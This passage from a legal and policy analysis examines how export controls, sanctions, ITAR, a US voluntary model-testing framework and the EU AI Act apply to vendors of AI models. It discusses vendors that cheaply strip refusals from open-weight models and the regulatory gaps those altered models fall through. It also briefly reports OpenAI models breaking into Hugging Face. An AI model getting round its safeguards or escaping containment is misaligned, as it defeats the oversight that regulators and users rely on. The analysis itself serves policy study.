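The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating the model's answer, rather than the model, as the export. Under the EAR, controlled "technology" includes information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to make a controlled centrifuge part, the explanation might need a licence even if access to the model did not. This approach avoids the argument about release, since the customer plainly receives the answer. It also would not restrict the lease. Lutnick's letter didn't take this approach. It named no controlled item and covered the models as a whole.

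Rozenshtein's theory would matter more to vendors than Lutnick's. Under Rozenshtein's theory, a vendor that runs an open-weight model would itself be sending the controlled information, so it couldn't shift responsibility to the lab. The vendor might have a defence if the model had only repeated information already in published papers.

Lutnick tied the withdrawal to the risks that the models now presented, not to any doubt about his authority, so Commerce could issue another such order. An American vendor also can't assume that the old opinions protect every sale. A separate part of the EAR requires Americans to get a licence before knowingly providing services that support military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries, whether or not they export anything. Because this rule covers only knowing support, it has little effect on a vendor that never asks who its customers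 are.

### Remote access and the bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS can't yet regulate remote access, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant that power.

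Supporters were still urging Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act in late June, as in FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). They were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips they can't buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly to address even that concern. The bill wouldn't by itself require a vendor to get a licence to sell a model's answers. BIS would first have to write a rule, and the model or something in its answers would have to be a controlled item.

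On 15 November, without waiting for the bill, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, including through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that the rule closes a loophole through which Chinese companies had been using chips they were not allowed to import.

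This rule concerns computing power, so it doesn't settle whether the student in Toronto has received an export. It could still affect a vendor that runs an open-weight model on rented servers abroad, because the data centre's operator may have trouble buying chips or start asking the vendor who its customers are.

### Model weights, private and published

Export law applies much more naturally to handing over a model's weights than to answering a prompt, because the recipient gets the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on model weights in what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and exempted open-weight models. Companies could not send the covered weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in certain favoured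 countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review says BIS rescinded the rule, while Mayer Brown says the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, nobody now enforces the rule's special category for model weights. Companies with private weights must still follow the general export rules, which allow most unlisted software to go to most countries but not to embargoed ones.

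This old control would have affected few vendors, since labs seldom let a vendor hold a closed model's weights. Amazon does host such weights. EdgeRunner and Smack hold the weights of models they trained or altered, but those models are probably far below the threshold.

For vendors, the exclusion for published material matters more. Under section 734.7, the EAR generally does not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on. A vendor that downloads GLM-5.3 or gpt-oss-20b and puts an unaltered copy on a server in Brazil is therefore moving something the EAR no longer covers.

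The exclusion for published models doesn't necessarily cover an altered version that the vendor keeps private. Abliteration.ai, for example, started from published weights, but its version with suppressed refusals is a new file. If the firm put that file on a public website, the exclusion would probably apply. The law may therefore restrict a company that shares a reduced-refusal model with one customer abroad more than a company that publishes it for everyone. This makes sense as protection for free speech, which is part of the exclusion's purpose, but it is a poor way to keep hacking tools from foreign attackers.

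According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used the same exclusion for Fable 5 because so many people had access to it. The argument seems weaker for Fable 5, since the public could use it but could not obtain or pass on a copy.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a model's weights are public. Chips are an obvious candidate, because running a large model takes expensive hardware even when the download is free. But customers who send prompts to an American host don't need chips of their own.

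### Sanctioned buyers

Sanctions apply to a vendor's customers more directly than export rules do. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can prohibit Americans from dealing with particular people, companies and countries without having to show that a model crossed a border. Its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. OFAC can also impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know its customer was under sanctions.

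That is a serious risk for a vendor that asks only for a payment card. If a sanctioned Iranian company pays through a cousin's card in Dubai, the vendor may break the law by selling it a $20 subscription. The vendor's payment processor may catch some of these customers. A vendor that takes cryptocurrency and keeps no prompts has much less information to identify them with, although its ignorance might persuade OFAC to reduce the penalty.

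Congress has limited how these powers apply to "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argued in its lawsuit that this limit covers Fable 5 and its answers. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption in OFAC's rules as one for material that already exists, which fits a published file of weights better than an answer the model writes on request. A website that offers the weights to everyone as a free download therefore has a stronger defence than a vendor that sells answers to a sanctioned buyer.

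The United States doesn't have comprehensive sanctions on China, although it has sanctioned many Chinese companies and officials. A reseller who supplies Claude to a student in Shanghai is breaking Anthropic's country rule but not necessarily any American law.

### Models trained on military data

A vendor that builds models for soldiers may fall under a stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. ITAR covers weapons, the "technical data" needed to design, build, operate or repair them, and help that an American company gives to foreign forces. A company needs permission to share technical data with a foreign national, even an engineer from a close ally who works in the company's own office.

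Suppose a vendor trains a model on the repair manual for a fighter aircraft's radar. A Polish mechanic asks the model about a fault, and the answer reproduces a controlled repair procedure. The vendor has probably exported technical data, even though no employee chose to send it and the mechanic never saw the manual.

The training records therefore matter. Public field manuals are outside ITAR, so a model trained only on them may be too. EdgeRunner-Camo's developers drew on 1.4 million conversations that soldiers had with CamoGPT, and some soldiers may have pasted in details of equipment. If one conversation in 10,000 contained controlled data, the developers would have to find and remove 140 conversations or restrict the finished model. Removing the data after training would be much harder, because nobody can easily locate it among billions of parameters.

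A vendor also can't avoid ITAR by publishing the model. Putting software on a public website generally removes it from the EAR, but a company usually needs government approval before it makes technical data covered by ITAR public. EdgeRunner would have to settle whether it needs that approval before releasing EdgeRunner-Camo's weights publicly. Supplying the model to American troops raises far fewer problems.

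Smack's Omega plans strikes, so it could itself count as a military item, whatever Smack trained it on. If so, the company would need permission to sell it to the British Army or to let a foreign engineer work on it.

General models raise a similar problem. Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate information controlled under both ITAR and the EAR, and that rules written for single transfers between known parties are badly suited to systems that answer anonymous users on demand. A vendor with a million conversations a day would need software that recognises controlled missile data, but might not be allowed to see the data needed to test that software.

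### The voluntary testing framework

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which labs would cooperate with the government before releasing their strongest models. It also said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The administration finished the framework in early August but has not published it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework calls for government testing only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which mostly means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American open-weight models are exempt, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the text rules out reading it as restricting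 open models after their release.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare. Conner's questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and had argued the case at length in its August publication *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

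According to the August article, the government's actions together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The Commerce Department first showed that it could take a model off the market. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had already shared with the government. The administration approved a wider launch in early July. OpenAI could legally have refused to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product.

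This fairly describes the position of the three largest American labs. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, which suggests they don't see it as truly optional. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The main complaint is that the government acts in secret, without clear authority from Congress, and could approve one company's model while delaying a rival's. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that the tests for deciding which models are covered will be classified, so a lab could be unsure whether the "voluntary" scheme applies to it.

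The framework doesn't apply to a vendor that builds on someone else's model, but it can still delay the vendor's access to that model, as it did for anyone waiting to use GPT-5.6. Nobody has to submit a reduced-refusal version of an open-weight model for testing, however dangerous it is.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government should include open models in the review because a model's ordinary use creates foreseeable risks whether or not its developer publishes the weights. It acknowledges that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved closed models. The case for including open models is strongest before release, because published copies can't be recalled if a later test goes badly. But an American review would not stop a Chinese lab from publishing, and many of these vendors use Chinese models.

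Several bills would replace the secret framework with public law. Kelley reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and new language in it on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems. These proposals mainly target labs, so they might not cover a vendor that alters a published model unless Congress writes a rule for altered models, as the European Union has.

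### When the EU treats a vendor as the model's provider

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, usually the lab that trained it. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

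Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a vendor that changes someone else's model counts as the provider of the changed version if the change used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the vendor can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

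A cheap alteration uses far less computation than either threshold. Vonk put the cost of suppressing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. If all of that went on renting chips at $2 an hour, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the vendor would get 600 hours and about 8.6 × 10^20 operations. The lower threshold is nearly 40 times higher. The threshold for a model with systemic risk is roughly 3,900 times higher, and reaching it at the same prices would cost about $4.6 million.

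Because the threshold is an amount of computation, a vendor can remove most of a model's refusals without becoming its provider, while a company that spends $5 million training the same model in Finnish might become one. Computation is easy to measure, and a vendor can work it out from its invoices, but it is a poor measure of how much a change to a model affects its danger. The threshold is indicative under the guidelines, so the Commission could depart from it in an extreme case, though a vendor that had relied on the published number would have good grounds to object.

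Z.ai would remain the provider of the original GLM-5.3, but it didn't suppress the refusals. So the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to test the altered version.

The vendor still has duties for the product it builds. A chat service must generally tell users they are talking to an AI. If a vendor turns a general model into a tool for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the vendor becomes the provider of that system, however little computation it used. Selling unrestricted answers to any paying customer isn't in itself a high-risk use.

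The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company supplies them. EdgeRunner could therefore sell a field assistant to the Dutch army without following the Act. If it sold the same assistant to the Dutch police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply. Under the exemption, each country's armed forces and laws determine what a military model should refuse.

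The table assumes an American vendor that also sells in Europe. Vendors that knowingly serve foreign military intelligence need a licence in every case.

| Vendor | General export rules (EAR) | Arms-export rules (ITAR) | Sanctions | US testing framework | EU rule on altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a closed model for its product, like Legion | Unclear whether answers are exports | Unclear for answers about weapons | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind |
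| Cheaply alters an open-weight model and sells its answers, like Abliteration.ai | Unclear whether answers are exports | Unclear for answers about weapons | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind |
| Cheaply alters an open-weight model and publishes the weights | Does not bind | Does not bind, unless it added controlled data | Unclear | Does not bind | Does not bind |
| Trains a private model on military records, like EdgeRunner | Binds if it sends the weights abroad and ITAR doesn't apply | Unclear without knowing what the records contain | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind for purely military products |
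| Resells a closed model to customers in China | Unclear whether answers are exports | Unclear for answers about weapons | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind |
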